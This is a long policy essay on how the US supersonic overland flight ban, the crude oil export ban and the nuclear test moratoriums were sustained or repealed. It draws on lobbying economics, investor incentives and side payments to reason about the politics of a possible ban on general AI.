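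In 1986 the agency asked for information about noise limits for future supersonic aircraft. It proposed limits in 1990 but withdrew the proposal in 1994 because it wanted more research. No American company had a supersonic airliner to sell, so nobody lost orders because of the delay.

A ban can reduce opposition to itself by preventing companies from being founded. The companies that would gain most from repeal are those that would have grown up without the ban. Since they don't exist, they have no revenue to spend on lobbyists and no employees in any senator's state.

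But the ban may not fully explain the silence. Concorde could fly supersonically over the oceans, yet only British Airways and Air France, both then state-owned, bought it. Oil prices roughly quadrupled within a year of the ban, which made an aircraft that burned so much fuel far more expensive to run. Supersonic airliners might have failed even if they had been allowed to fly supersonically over land. General AI looks far more profitable than Concorde ever did, so a ban on it would probably leave more people wanting to enter the market.

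### What changed once Boom existed

Before Boom, Aerion planned a supersonic business jet. The Texas billionaire Robert Bass backed the company from the early 2000s, but it ran out of money in 2021. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to take the lead in writing rules for supersonic aircraft, and the FAA's *Noise Certification of Supersonic Airplanes* (2020) cited "renewed interest" in developing them.

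Blake Scholl founded Boom in 2014, while the ban was fully in force. This was possible because the ban did not cover flight over the oceans. Boom planned an airliner, Overture, that would fly at Mach 1.7 (1.7 times the speed of sound) over the oceans and more slowly over land, so investors could hope for a return even if the law never changed. They had invested more than $700 million by November 2023 and about $1 billion by the end of 2025, according to Sacra's *Boom Supersonic*. Japan Airlines contributed $10 million in 2017 and took an option on 20 aircraft.

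On 28 January 2025, Boom's test aircraft broke the sound barrier three times over California. Boom Supersonic (2025) announced two weeks later that no boom had reached the ground, and that Overture would use the same technique, Mach cutoff, to fly over land up to 50 per cent faster than ordinary airliners.

Mach cutoff works because sound travels faster in warm air. At cruising height it travels at about 295 metres per second, and near the ground at about 340. If an aircraft flies at a speed between the two, its shock waves bend upwards as they enter the warmer air and never reach the ground. In still air and average temperatures, the highest Mach number at which this works is therefore about

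340 / 295 ≈ 1.15.

Boom Supersonic says it could fly at up to Mach 1.3 over land in suitable weather. An ordinary airliner flies at about Mach 0.85, so Mach 1.3 would be some 50 per cent faster and Mach 1.15 about 35 per cent faster.

The physics is sound, and NASA had demonstrated the effect years earlier. Boom's own evidence is weaker, because the company placed microphones at a limited number of points, assessed the recordings itself, and retired the aircraft after two supersonic flights. Nobody has yet shown that an airliner can stay within the limit day after day, in changing weather, on a 2,500-mile route.

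That was enough to get politicians to act. Members of Congress introduced the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act in May 2025, and on 6 June, a little over four months after Boom's first supersonic flight, President Trump signed the executive order *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* reports that the order required the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December 2025.

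The bill's lead sponsors in the Senate are Ted Budd of North Carolina, where Boom built its factory, and John Hickenlooper of Colorado, where it has its headquarters. A company's presence in a state can help it win the support of that state's senators. The timing doesn't prove that Boom caused the order, since the administration wanted to remove many kinds of regulation and larger manufacturers were also interested. But by the spring of 2025 advocates of repeal could cite a flight, whereas in 2024 they had only a theory and some NASA research.

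### Where repeal stands

The FAA missed the deadline and released its proposal on 30 June 2026. The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the pressure of any boom that reaches the ground. The limit would be 0.11 pounds per square foot, roughly a twentieth of the pressure from Concorde. An operator would have to show the agency once that it could stay below this limit, and would then not need permission for each set of flights. The ban stays in force until the agency issues a final rule.

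Even then, no airline could start selling tickets. The rule does not cover noise during take-off and landing, and the FAA doesn't expect this rule alone to lead anyone to apply for approval of a new aircraft. The agency said in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) that it would propose a second rule later in the year. The executive order requires final noise standards by June 2027.

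The House passed its version of the bill on 24 March 2026, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate's version on 22 July. Both versions would give the FAA a year to lift the ban. If Congress does not pass a final bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. As with the chip limits, a later administration would find a statute harder to undo than a rule.

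### Who objected

Opposition was weak. The House passed the bill by voice vote, meaning too few members objected to force a recorded one. Before writing its proposal, the FAA held eight meetings with six manufacturers, including Boom and Boeing, and two trade associations. It lists no such meetings with residents' or environmental groups, although they could comment once the proposal was published.

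The most substantial criticism of supersonic airliners came from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group. Its researchers Kharina, MacDonald and Rutherford estimated in 2018 that a new supersonic airliner would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary one. The group's 2019 study modelled a fleet of 2,000 such aircraft and found that people in some places could hear 150 to 200 sonic booms a day.

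The second finding matters little if booms never reach the ground. The first still stands. Boom answers that its airliner could run on cleaner fuels, but this is not very convincing while those fuels are scarce and ordinary airliners could use them too. However, the law behind the ban concerns noise, so evidence about fuel had little bearing on whether the FAA should keep the ban. The agency also decided that the proposal did not need a detailed environmental review.

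The ban had weakened its defenders as well as its opponents. Shurcliff's league formed when millions of people had heard sonic booms and feared hearing them every day. By 2025 most Americans had never heard one from an airliner, so nobody had much reason to keep funding an organisation to oppose them. If a ban on general AI worked, its supporters would also struggle to keep their organisations funded.

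People who still cared about sonic booms also had little reason to oppose the proposal, because it would keep the protection they wanted. The FAA could offer that protection because a microphone can measure a boom. No instrument measures whether a general AI system will stay under human control, so a company would find it much harder to prove that it could build one without causing harm, and opponents could dispute any proof it gave.

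### A reform that would help most people and still lose

*Resistance to Reform* (1991), by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik, describes another reason why bans and other policies last. They asked why voters so often oppose free trade and similar reforms that later prove popular. In their model, some workers know that a reform will help them, but others would have to change industries and cannot tell in advance whether they would do well. A majority may therefore vote against a reform that would benefit a majority.

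Suppose a trade association of 100 AI companies must decide whether to campaign against a ban on general AI. Thirty members already know they would gain from repeal. The other 70 know that 25 of them would gain and 45 would lose business to more capable rivals, but none of the 70 knows which group it would be in.

| Members | Number | Effect of repeal on each |
|---|---|---|
| Know that they would gain | 30 | +$10 million |
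| Would gain, but don't know it | 25 | +$10 million |
| Would lose, but don't know it | 45 | −$8 million |

Repeal would help 55 of the 100, and the members together would be $190 million better off. But each of the 70 uncertain companies expects

(25 × $10 million − 45 × $8 million) / 70 ≈ −$1.6 million.

All 70 therefore vote against the campaign. They need not be timid, since the calculation assumes that they care only about the average result.

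If somebody else lifted the ban anyway, the winners would find out who they were, and 55 members would vote to keep it lifted. If a majority wrongly expects to gain and the reform goes ahead, the losers find out and can vote to undo it. But a rejected reform stays rejected, because nobody finds out who would have gained from it. Fernandez and Rodrik concluded that this kind of uncertainty favours the status quo. They pointed to countries such as South Korea and Chile, where authoritarian governments imposed reforms that retained support afterwards.

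The winners could promise to compensate the losers out of the extra $190 million, but they would have little reason to keep the promise once they had won, and the other companies know this. The argument also assumes that people can undo a reform they regret. That is reasonable for a tariff but may be false for general AI, because nobody can recall a system that thousands of people have copied.

The supersonic ban involves the same uncertainty. The FAA estimated that the industry would save about $1.6 million on paperwork over five years, but it could not estimate how many companies would enter the market, which routes they would fly, what they would charge or what profit they would make. If the regulator couldn't tell which companies would benefit, an airline or an engine maker could hardly be sure that it would. Boom was unusual because its whole business already depended on supersonic flight,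 so it knew it wanted the ban lifted.

### Who would want to build general AI, and who would pay their lobbyists

Start-ups that want to build general AI would be the nearest equivalent to Boom. Developers who release their models for anyone to download and change would also want to enter the market. Repeal might not help them much, because a government that replaced the ban with licences would probably want the developer to keep control of the system, and nobody can control a model after publishing it. A third group would be tool-AI companies that want to expand. For example, a company whose software drafts contracts for a lawyer's approval might want the software to negotiate and sign them by itself.

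The third group would have revenue and could afford lobbyists, although many of its members would be in the same position as the uncertain 70. Most start-ups could not afford them. Suppose that 200 start-ups hope to build general AI, and that each has an equal chance of being the one that wins a $20 billion prize. Each can then expect $100 million. A $200 million campaign that raises the chance of repeal by 5 percentage points would be worth only $5 million to each start-up, so none would pay for it.

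Investors would have more reason than founders to pay for lobbying, because they don't need to know which company will succeed. A venture fund that owned a quarter of each of the 200 companies would make $5 billion whichever one won. The same campaign would be worth $250 million to the fund, which is more than the campaign costs. No real fund owns that much of an industry, but the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $50 million to Leading the Future, were in roughly this position.

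Nvidia and the cloud companies don't need to know which start-up will win either, because they could sell or rent computers to all 200. They would have good reason to pay for a campaign and let the start-ups speak for it, since a young founder makes a more sympathetic witness in Congress than an executive from the world's largest chipmaker.

### How a long ban would thin them out

A start-up has to pay its staff while it waits for a ban to be lifted. If 300 companies wanted to build general AI when the ban began, and a third of those remaining gave up each year (the rate is a guess), about 40 would be left after five years and five after ten. New companies would be unlikely to replace them, because venture funds usually promise to return their investors' money within about ten years. Unless they expected repeal soon, the funds would avoid any company that could earn nothing until then.

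Investors' expectations about how long the ban would last could be self-fulfilling. If investors expected it to end in three years, they would keep funding start-ups, which would then press for repeal. That pressure would disappear if investors expected the ban to last thirty years and stopped funding them. A government that wanted a lasting ban would therefore gain a lot by convincing investors early that it would last.

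Exemptions would slow the loss of would-be entrants. The supersonic ban let Boom plan for ocean routes and apply for permission to test, and without those two options the company might never have raised money or made its demonstration flight. A ban on general AI that allowed research in approved laboratories would give would-be entrants a similar opportunity. So would a country that stayed outside the ban, where a company could build a system and invite American politicians to see it.

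### Companies that can wait

One objection is that AI companies would survive a ban on general AI. They could sell tool AI, as Boeing sold subsonic aircraft, and resume lobbying against the ban when the politics became more favorable.

Boeing survived, but it did not lead the campaign for repeal. A company that can do without a banned product may stop wanting it, and Boeing had a profitable business that supersonic airliners might have disrupted. A new supersonic design would also have taken billions of dollars and perhaps a decade to develop.

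AI companies would find it much easier to return to general AI, because it uses the same chips, many of the same methods and the same engineers as broad tool AI. A company that sold a very capable assistant might be able to turn it into general AI, perhaps within months, mainly by training it to work for longer without supervision. The company would also have a good idea of what general AI would be worth to its customers, so it would face less of the uncertainty that Fernandez and Rodrik describe.

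A company can keep going by selling something else, as Boom has. In December 2025 Boom Supersonic (2025) announced $300 million of new investment and a $1.25 billion order for gas turbines to power AI data centres. By November 2026 it had run the core of an engine meant for both the turbines and its airliner, Overture (Kardoudi 2026, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*). The turbines may pay for the airliner or replace it. Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026) reports growing doubts that Overture will fly passengers by 2029. Boom would now also lose business if a ban on general AI left data centres idle.

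The objection is therefore right about companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which could sell tools for as long as a ban lasted, but mostly wrong about start-ups with nothing to sell except general AI. After ten years the ban would have fewer opponents, but the richest would remain, and a small group of rich companies is the kind Olson expected to organise most easily.

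## Oil producers against refiners in the repeal of the US crude export ban

Hardly any company made money from the ban on supersonic flight over land, so no company spent much to defend it. The US ban on exporting crude oil, by contrast, helped American refiners buy oil below the world price for several years. When oil producers pressed Congress to end the ban, four refiners formed a lobby to keep it. With a few large companies on each side, the fight was what Wilson called interest-group politics. The producers won in December 2015, 21 months after the refiners organised.

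### A ban that mattered little until shale drilling

From October 1973 to March 1974, Arab members of the oil cartel OPEC refused to sell oil to the United States because it had supported Israel in a war. Congress responded in 1975 with a law that banned most exports of American crude oil. Producers could still sell to Canada, for example, and could export small amounts of Californian oil (Government Accountability Office, *Crude Oil Markets*, 2020).

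For more than thirty years, few producers had reason to object to the ban. American output was mostly falling, and domestic refiners bought all of it and imported more oil as well. Around 2009, producers began to extract oil from shale by combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, and output rose from 5.4 million barrels a day in 2009 to 9.4 million in 2015.

Most of the new oil was light and low in sulphur, but many American refineries had equipment designed for heavy crude. The new fields also had too few pipelines. Producers who could not sell abroad had to cut their prices until domestic refiners would take the oil. At one point in 2011, West Texas Intermediate, the main American benchmark, sold for about $31 a barrel less than international crude.

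Refiners did not have to pass this discount on to drivers. The ban did not cover petrol or diesel, so refiners could export them, and American petrol prices followed Brent, the North Sea benchmark. Refiners could therefore buy crude at the American price and sell petrol at the world price.

### What the price gap was worth

Multiplying the price gap between Brent and WTI crude by US output gives an upper estimate of what producers lost. The prices and output come from *Effects of Removing Restrictions on U.S. Crude Oil Exports* (2015) by the EIA, the US Department of Energy's statistical agency.

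| Year | Gap per barrel | Barrels a day | Gap × barrels × 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $10.58 | 7.46 million | $28.8 billion |
| 2014 | $5.62 | 8.71 million | $17.9 billion |

The ban caused only part of the gap between WTI and Brent prices. EIA expected WTI to sell for $6 to $8 less than Brent even with free exports, because of the cost of moving oil from Oklahoma to overseas buyers. Subtracting $7, the midpoint, leaves $3.58 a barrel in 2013, or $9.7 billion for the year, and nothing in 2014. *Decomposing Crude Price Differentials* (Agerton and Upton, 2019) attributes half to three-quarters of the unusual discount on oil from the middle of the country to scarce pipelines. If the ban caused all the rest, it cost producers $7 billion to $14 billion in 2013. Some of that money went to the railways that carried oil where there were no pipelines, rather than to refiners.

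The larger stake was in the future. EIA modelled the year 2025 with and without the ban. If output reached only about 10 million barrels a day, repeal would change almost nothing. If new drilling raised it to nearly 14 million, repeal would raise WTI by $5.87 a barrel, and producers would gain

$5.87 × 13.9 million × 365 ≈ $29.7 billion

in that year, while refiners' gross profits would be $22.7 billion lower. These are rough figures, and producers' revenue is not quite comparable with refiners' profits. But they suggest that the companies harmed by the ban had somewhat more to fight for than the companies it helped.

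### The two coalitions

In March 2014, four refiners launched Consumers and Refiners United for Domestic Energy (CRUDE), which Marine Link (2014) called the first major lobbying effort to keep the ban. Producers for American Crude Oil Exports (PACE) formed in October to lobby for repeal. Its founders included ConocoPhillips, Chesapeake, Marathon Oil, Occidental and Hess, according to *Independents Unite to Lobby for US Crude Exports*. It later had 16 members. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, also wanted repeal.

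CRUDE's four members, Alon USA, Monroe Energy, PBF Energy and Philadelphia Energy Solutions, refined 1.3 million barrels a day, only about 7 per cent of the country's capacity. Their share was small partly because companies that both produced and refined oil could gain more from exporting crude than they lost on refining it, as Jeffrey Warmann, the head of Monroe, explained to a Senate committee in *Prepared Testimony of Jeffrey Warmann* (2015). Even the refiners' own trade association wanted the ban lifted.

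Seven per cent of $22.7 billion is about $1.6 billion a year, so the four refiners had ample reason to pay for a campaign if they expected output to keep growing. Other refiners that produced no oil could leave the campaign to them. Valero was much larger than any of the four, and its refining profits had nearly doubled, according to Mandel (2015) in *Crude export shift would hit refiners, not drivers*, but Warmann did not name it among CRUDE's members.

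The producers' campaign was much bigger than the refiners'. UPI (2015), citing the New York Times, compared its machinery to a presidential campaign's and reported that supporters of repeal gave the Brookings Institution, a think tank, more than $1 million a year. PACE ran advertisements against four wavering members of the House, arguing that a nuclear deal would let Iran export oil while Americans could not (SEJ's *Oil Lobby Ads Target House Reps as Panel Nears Vote on Exports*). In the second half of 2015, Chevron and Petrodome Energy each gave $1 million to a super PAC for Senate Republicans, and Devon Energy gave $750,000, according to SEJ's *Fossil Fuel Super PAC Gifts Came Before Congress Ended Oil Export Ban*. Most Senate Republicans already favoured repeal, so these gifts probably changed few votes on it.

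### The argument over petrol prices

Neither side could expect voters to care about its profits, so both claimed to be protecting drivers.

| Study | Who asked for it | Effect of repeal on US crude | Effect on petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2014 | Senator Lisa Murkowski, a supporter of repeal | Up $2 to $8 a barrel | Down by as much as 13 cents a gallon |
| Stancil & Co., July 2015 | CRUDE | Up $3 a barrel | Up |
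| EIA, September 2015 | Senators, including Murkowski | Up by at most $5.87 in 2025 | Unchanged, or about a cent lower in 2025 |

The GAO figures come from GAO's *Changing Crude Oil Markets* (2014) and Kamalick's *US congressional study sees benefits in renewed crude exports* (2014), and the refiners' figures come from Oil & Gas Journal's *Removing crude oil export ban would raise product prices, study finds*. The studies agreed that repeal would raise the price of American crude, but disagreed about whether drivers would pay more for petrol. GAO and EIA reasoned that higher crude prices would encourage American producers to drill more, which would slightly lower the world price of oil and so the price of petrol. API said the EIA study provided "final, non-partisan confirmation" that the restrictions hurt consumers (API's *EIA report confirms need for bipartisan action on crude exports* (2015)).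 But the difference was small, at one cent a gallon, or about $5 a year for a driver who used 500 gallons.

CRUDE's case was weaker. Warmann told senators that the ban had saved a family with one car more than $1,000 on petrol in the past year. By EIA's figures, petrol cost $1.04 a gallon less in early 2015 than the 2014 average, so the car would have had to burn nearly 1,000 gallons to save $1,000. The price of Brent crude had also fallen by almost half, which made fuel cheaper in countries that had no such ban.

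CRUDE had more success arguing that the effect on petrol prices was uncertain. It paid for a poll in New Hampshire in which 78 per cent of voters wanted the government to be certain of that effect before it changed the law. Its spokesman argued that politicians who voted for exports took "a huge political risk", since nobody could be certain (Snow, in *GAO sees differing crude, product price impacts with more exports*). Defenders of a ban on general AI could make the same argument against lifting it, with far more justification.

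### How the producers got their repeal

The government had begun to loosen the ban before Congress voted. The Commerce Department ruled that condensate, a very light oil, counted as a refined product once it had passed through a distillation tower, so companies could export it without a licence. In August 2015 the department reportedly also approved swaps of American light crude for Mexican heavy crude. The amounts were small, but as with Nvidia's chips, an agency could weaken the restriction by reinterpreting it.

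In October 2015 the House voted to repeal the ban. President Obama threatened a veto, and the Sierra Club (2015), a large environmental group, applauded the threat. Environmentalists opposed repeal because they wanted less drilling, which for a time put them on the same side as the refiners, who wanted cheap oil.

Republican leaders then moved repeal into the bill that funded the federal government for 2016. In return, Democrats got extensions of several years for wind and solar tax credits. Neither the export ban nor its repeal hurt wind and solar companies, but they benefited from the deal because Democrats wanted to help them and the producers' allies needed Democratic votes in the Senate and Obama's signature. On 18 December both houses passed the bill by wide margins and Obama signed it. The law, as Energy Bulletin quotes it, provides that "no official of the Federal Government shall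 impose or enforce any restriction" on crude exports, although it lets the president restrict them temporarily in an emergency.

The refiners received a side payment of their own. American manufacturers could already deduct part of their profits from their taxable income, and for oil companies the rate was 6 per cent. The law let independent refiners leave out 75 per cent of their oil transport costs when they calculated those profits, which made the deduction larger. With a corporate tax rate of 35 per cent, the relief came to at most

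75% × 6% × 35% = 1.575%

of what a refiner spent on transporting oil. Congressional Research Service's *Crude Oil Exports and Related Provisions in P.L. 114-113* (2016) expected "fairly modest effects". Congress's tax analysts valued the relief at $1.9 billion over ten years, and a tax lawyer thought only a handful of refiners would benefit, according to Energy Voice.

Senator Tom Carper of Delaware, where PBF has a refinery, had proposed a tax credit of up to $3 a barrel (BOE Report). The full credit would have been worth $1.4 billion a year to CRUDE's four members alone. The refiners got much less, probably because they had little to bargain with. The producers' allies needed Democrats more than they needed refiners, and by late 2015 the price gap had shrunk so far that the ban was worth little to anyone.

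Shipowners did better in one respect, because the law raised the annual subsidy for each ship in a federal programme from $3.1 million to about $5 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. But those ships trade abroad, so the subsidy did not go to the ships that stood to lose business, which carried crude between American ports.

### After repeal

US crude exports rose from 465,000 barrels a day in 2015 to almost 3 million in 2019, and averaged 4.1 million in the first half of 2023, according to RBN Energy's *Swap It Out*. In 2016 producers' prices rose by 4 to 8 per cent relative to Brent in four of the five largest oil states. The gap between petrol and crude prices, a rough measure of refiners' margins, fell by 9 to 17 per cent across the five. GAO, which found these changes in monthly prices, could not prove that repeal caused them. Most of the increase in producers' relative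 prices faded within one to three years, partly because output again grew faster than pipeline capacity.

Refiners could not charge drivers more, because world markets still set the price of petrol. CRUDE had therefore been wrong about petrol prices, but its members had good reason to fear for their profits. The refiner Philadelphia Energy Solutions filed for bankruptcy in January 2018. It mainly blamed the cost of complying with biofuel rules, though it had also lost its supply of cheap domestic crude. Builders of American tankers suffered too. An industry representative told GAO that employment at one of the last two shipyards able to build them had fallen 90 per cent from its peak.

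The refiners' tax relief was due to last until the end of 2021, but Congress abolished the underlying deduction from 2018 as part of a tax reform. The same reform lowered the corporate tax rate, which benefited both refiners and producers.

Repeal also made exports legal by default, so refiners that wanted a ban would now have to persuade the government to impose one, whereas in 2014 they only had to persuade it to keep the existing ban. Some people talked of limiting exports again in 2026, when Iranian attacks on shipping drove up oil prices. Argus Media cites Federal Reserve economists who had concluded that a new ban could bring some refineries a "short-run bonanza" without making fuel cheaper for Americans.

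### Why the refiners' investments did not save the ban

Companies that profit from a policy often keep it alive long after its original purpose has gone. The usual explanation is that they lobby for it. In *Policy Persistence* (1995; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1999), Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris point out that this explanation is incomplete, because companies strong enough to keep a policy should have been strong enough to obtain it in the first place. They argue that companies invest in adapting to a policy once it exists, which changes how much they will pay to keep it.

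Suppose a company earns $80 million a year in its present business. A proposed policy would let it earn $100 million in another business, and switching costs $10 million. Over one year, the policy is worth

$100m − $10m − $80m = $10 million

to the company. Once it has switched, losing the policy would force it to spend another $10 million to switch back, so keeping the policy is worth

$100m − ($80m − $10m) = $30 million.

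If successful lobbying costs $20 million, the company will not pay to create the policy but will pay to keep it. The same effect would make the owner of a finished data centre fight a ban on general AI harder than the owner of an empty field would, but in the oil case it protects the restriction.

American refiners had adapted to the ban, and Warmann spoke of billions of dollars invested in getting shale oil to refineries. But Coate and Morris write that the theory "critically depends" on the assumption that only the beneficiaries lobby. They had in mind citizens who each lose too little to organise. The losers from the export ban were oil companies, which had also invested heavily in wells and would gain from repeal for as long as those wells produced.

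Fear of repeal probably also kept refiners from investing more. The EIA put the construction cost of a simple new refinery at $6.50 to $7 per barrel processed if investors wanted an 18 per cent return and their money back in ten years. The cost per barrel was nearly half that if they felt safe enough to accept 12 per cent over 25 years. When investors expect a ban to end, they put less money into businesses that would defend it. The discount on American crude had lasted only a few years, and a refinery that had adapted to shale oil could still make petrol from it after repeal, at a lower profit.

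In an appendix, Coate and Morris add that a policy may also fail to persist because its beneficiaries each leave the lobbying to the others, or because politicians find a cheaper way to give them money. Both situations resemble what happened to the refiners.

### Tool-AI firms as defenders of a ban

A company that sold tool AI, such as software for reading medical scans, would have most reason to defend a ban on general AI if it had spent heavily on things that general AI would make worthless, like specialised training data and regulatory approvals.

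Companies that could build both kinds of AI, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, would behave more like the oil companies that owned refineries. If they dominated the market for tools, the industry's trade associations would probably favour repeal, and companies that wanted to keep the ban would need their own lobby, as CRUDE's members did.

Growth in the market for tool AI would further weaken the ban's defenders. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2002), in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying*, argue that newcomers to an expanding industry compete away the gains from lobbying, so existing companies lobby less. In a declining industry nobody wants to enter, so the survivors keep what they win. Many new firms would probably enter a booming market for tool AI. The most determined commercial defenders of the ban might instead be older businesses that general AI would ruin, such as accountancy or translation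 firms.

Buying the tool companies' consent need not be expensive. Suppose five more years of the ban would earn a tool company an extra $500 million ($100 million a year), and the company could make the ban 20 percentage points more likely to last that long by opposing repeal. Opposing repeal would then be worth $100 million to the company, before the cost of doing so, and it should accept any larger offer. Paying 100 such companies $100 million each would cost $10 billion, a fifth of what repeal was worth to the five firms in one year in the invented example. The price would be lower if the tool companies expected to lose anyway.

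Groups that benefit from the ban should be wary of compensation promised over many years, given what happened to the refiners' tax relief. Payment in advance would be safer. So would a licence to build general AI, which would also give them a reason to support repeal. Governments have made similar bargains, for example with the weapons laboratories that wanted nuclear tests to continue.

Citizens who feared losing control of general AI would get nothing from such payments and would lose their richest allies. Politicians who represented them might still accept a trade, as Democrats did for wind and solar power. The companies seeking repeal could offer help for workers who lost their jobs to AI, or money for safety research, in a spending bill that Congress had to pass within days.

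## National governments and the moratoriums on nuclear tests

Governments that have promised each other to stop doing something can start again without anyone's permission, unlike oil producers, who needed a vote in Congress before they could export crude freely. The nuclear powers have twice stopped testing weapons after making such promises. The first halt, by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, lasted less than three years. The second began in the early 1990s and officially continues. Both times, weapons laboratories and military chiefs pressed for more tests.

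### The halt that collapsed

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and people around the world came to fear the radioactive fallout. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the other two did, and talks on a permanent treaty opened in Geneva on 31 October.

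*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified records to show that Eisenhower's administration was divided over whether to stop nuclear tests. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, wanted to keep testing, as did senior Pentagon officials. Edward Teller, the physicist who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, was trying to develop small battlefield weapons and wanted an exception for small underground tests. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles favoured a halt because he feared that the United States would lose allies if it looked militaristic. The president's science advisers also favoured a halt, and a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe argued that it would preserve America's lead. Eisenhower sided with Dulles and the advisers, complaining that the commission's position "offered no prospect except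 an arms race into the indefinite future".

The opponents then argued that the Soviets could cheat. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. A few months later, US Air Force analysts reported that small Soviet earthquakes were much more common than the experts had assumed. Since an earthquake can look like an underground test, inspectors would have to visit far more sites. The estimate was wrong, but it made the Geneva talks harder, and because the work was secret, several years passed before anyone found the error.

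Teller added that the Soviets could muffle an underground explosion, though a scientist from the rival laboratory at Los Alamos disagreed. Some of the people best able to judge whether a restriction could be enforced also had reason to want it lifted, as with Nvidia and the tracking of its chips.

The one-year promise expired before the talks ended. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but said it would give notice first. After that, the moratorium continued only because neither side wanted to be the first to end it.

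President Kennedy came under even more pressure. In July 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recommended preparing to resume tests (*Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President's Adviser on Disarmament*). Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, wrote that underground tests should restart as soon as politically expedient. Intelligence agencies could not tell whether the Soviets were already testing in secret. In August Kennedy told the National Security Council that the country should resume testing "fairly soon", but he worried about the reaction at the United Nations (Bundy, 1961, *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*).

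The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was under similar pressure from his military and resumed testing first. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of 45 tests in 65 days. Kennedy resumed underground tests in mid-September and atmospheric ones the following spring. Since Kennedy had been leaning towards resuming tests, the moratorium might well have ended within a year even if Khrushchev had waited.

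The Soviets gained from resuming tests first. American officials estimated that the Soviets had been preparing the test sites since the spring and designing weapons since 1958, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. The officials thought Soviet designers had caught up in parts of hydrogen-bomb technology and perhaps overtaken the Americans. The United States had dismantled most of its test equipment and found it hard to start again. Teller later complained that American laboratories had been told to slow down while the Soviets prepared. He was not a neutral source, but the official estimate partly supports him.

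In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed a ban and could probably have blocked it in the Senate. They accepted the treaty once the White House met their conditions, which included further testing and better monitoring. The laboratories kept testing underground for another three decades.

### Paying the laboratories to stop

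The next American halt began in 1992, with the Cold War over, when Congress added a nine-month moratorium to a spending bill that also funded a giant particle accelerator. President George H. W. Bush signed the bill. The American Institute of Physics reported that President Clinton then extended the halt despite pressure from the Joint Chiefs, the Department of Energy and scientists at the weapons laboratories.

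The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, now had far less to do. Congress gave them new work through the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which checks that old warheads still function by using supercomputers, lasers and small experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. In August 1995 Clinton announced that the United States would seek a treaty against nuclear explosions of any size, and cited assurances from the laboratories' directors that they could maintain the weapons without tests (Department of Energy (2017)). Six weeks later he promised to keep all three laboratories, according to AIP's *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (1995).

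Issues in Science and Technology's *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade* calls the stockpile stewardship programme a "political payoff" to laboratories that had helped to block test bans for decades, and describes a promise of $4.5 billion a year for ten years. The figures for 2001 come from Gioconda (2000), an Energy Department official's testimony to Congress.

| Period | US budget for nuclear weapons work |
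|---|---|
| Cold War average, in 1999 dollars and including waste management | About $4 billion a year |
| 1995, the lowest after the Cold War | $3.2 billion |
| 2000, requested | $4.53 billion |
| 2001, requested | $4.59 billion |

The $4.5 billion a year was $1.3 billion more than the 1995 budget, or an extra $13 billion over the decade. That is about seven times the tax relief that oil refiners received when Congress lifted the export ban. The laboratories also had much more to bargain with than the refiners, because few senators would have felt able to contradict their directors if they had told the Senate that the weapons would become unreliable without tests.

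Some of the money paid for work that a country needs if it doesn't test its weapons. The critics thought the government could save about $2.6 billion a year by dropping unnecessary programmes and keeping fewer warheads, which would leave roughly $1.9 billion for maintenance. They wanted a much smaller arsenal than the Pentagon did, so they may have underestimated the cost of maintaining the Pentagon's. But even if they were only half right, the payment was generous. Weapons plants in South Carolina, Missouri and Tennessee received money as well as the laboratories, which gave more members of Congress a reason to protect the funding.

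Stewardship also dealt with Teller's complaint. The laboratories kept their weapons designers, and the government kept the ability to test within two to three years of a presidential order. The designers still had interesting work and the Pentagon knew how to resume testing, so both could tolerate the halt.

A similar bargain with AI companies would be far more expensive. The government was the weapons laboratories' only customer and could pay them for different work, but Anthropic and OpenAI sell to customers around the world. A payment of $4.5 billion a year would be small compared with the hundreds of billions they have planned to spend on computing.

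### The treaty's defeat and Trump's order

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in 1996. US ratification needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999. Opponents such as James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, feared that confidence in untested weapons would decline.

The moratorium remained in place after the vote. *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that most lawmakers still supported it, but predicted that support for stewardship spending would almost certainly decline. A few months later, the administration asked for 6.3 per cent more for that spending. For 2026, the government requested $4.2 billion for the research part of the weapons programme alone.

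American law has not clearly required the moratorium since the 1990s. The 1992 amendment banned tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state conducted one, and India and Pakistan both tested in 1998. North Korea has tested six times since then. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) notes that successive presidents kept to the moratorium anyway. It helped that the moratorium continues by default, while a president who wants a test must order it, wait for the preparations and defend it to the people of Nevada.

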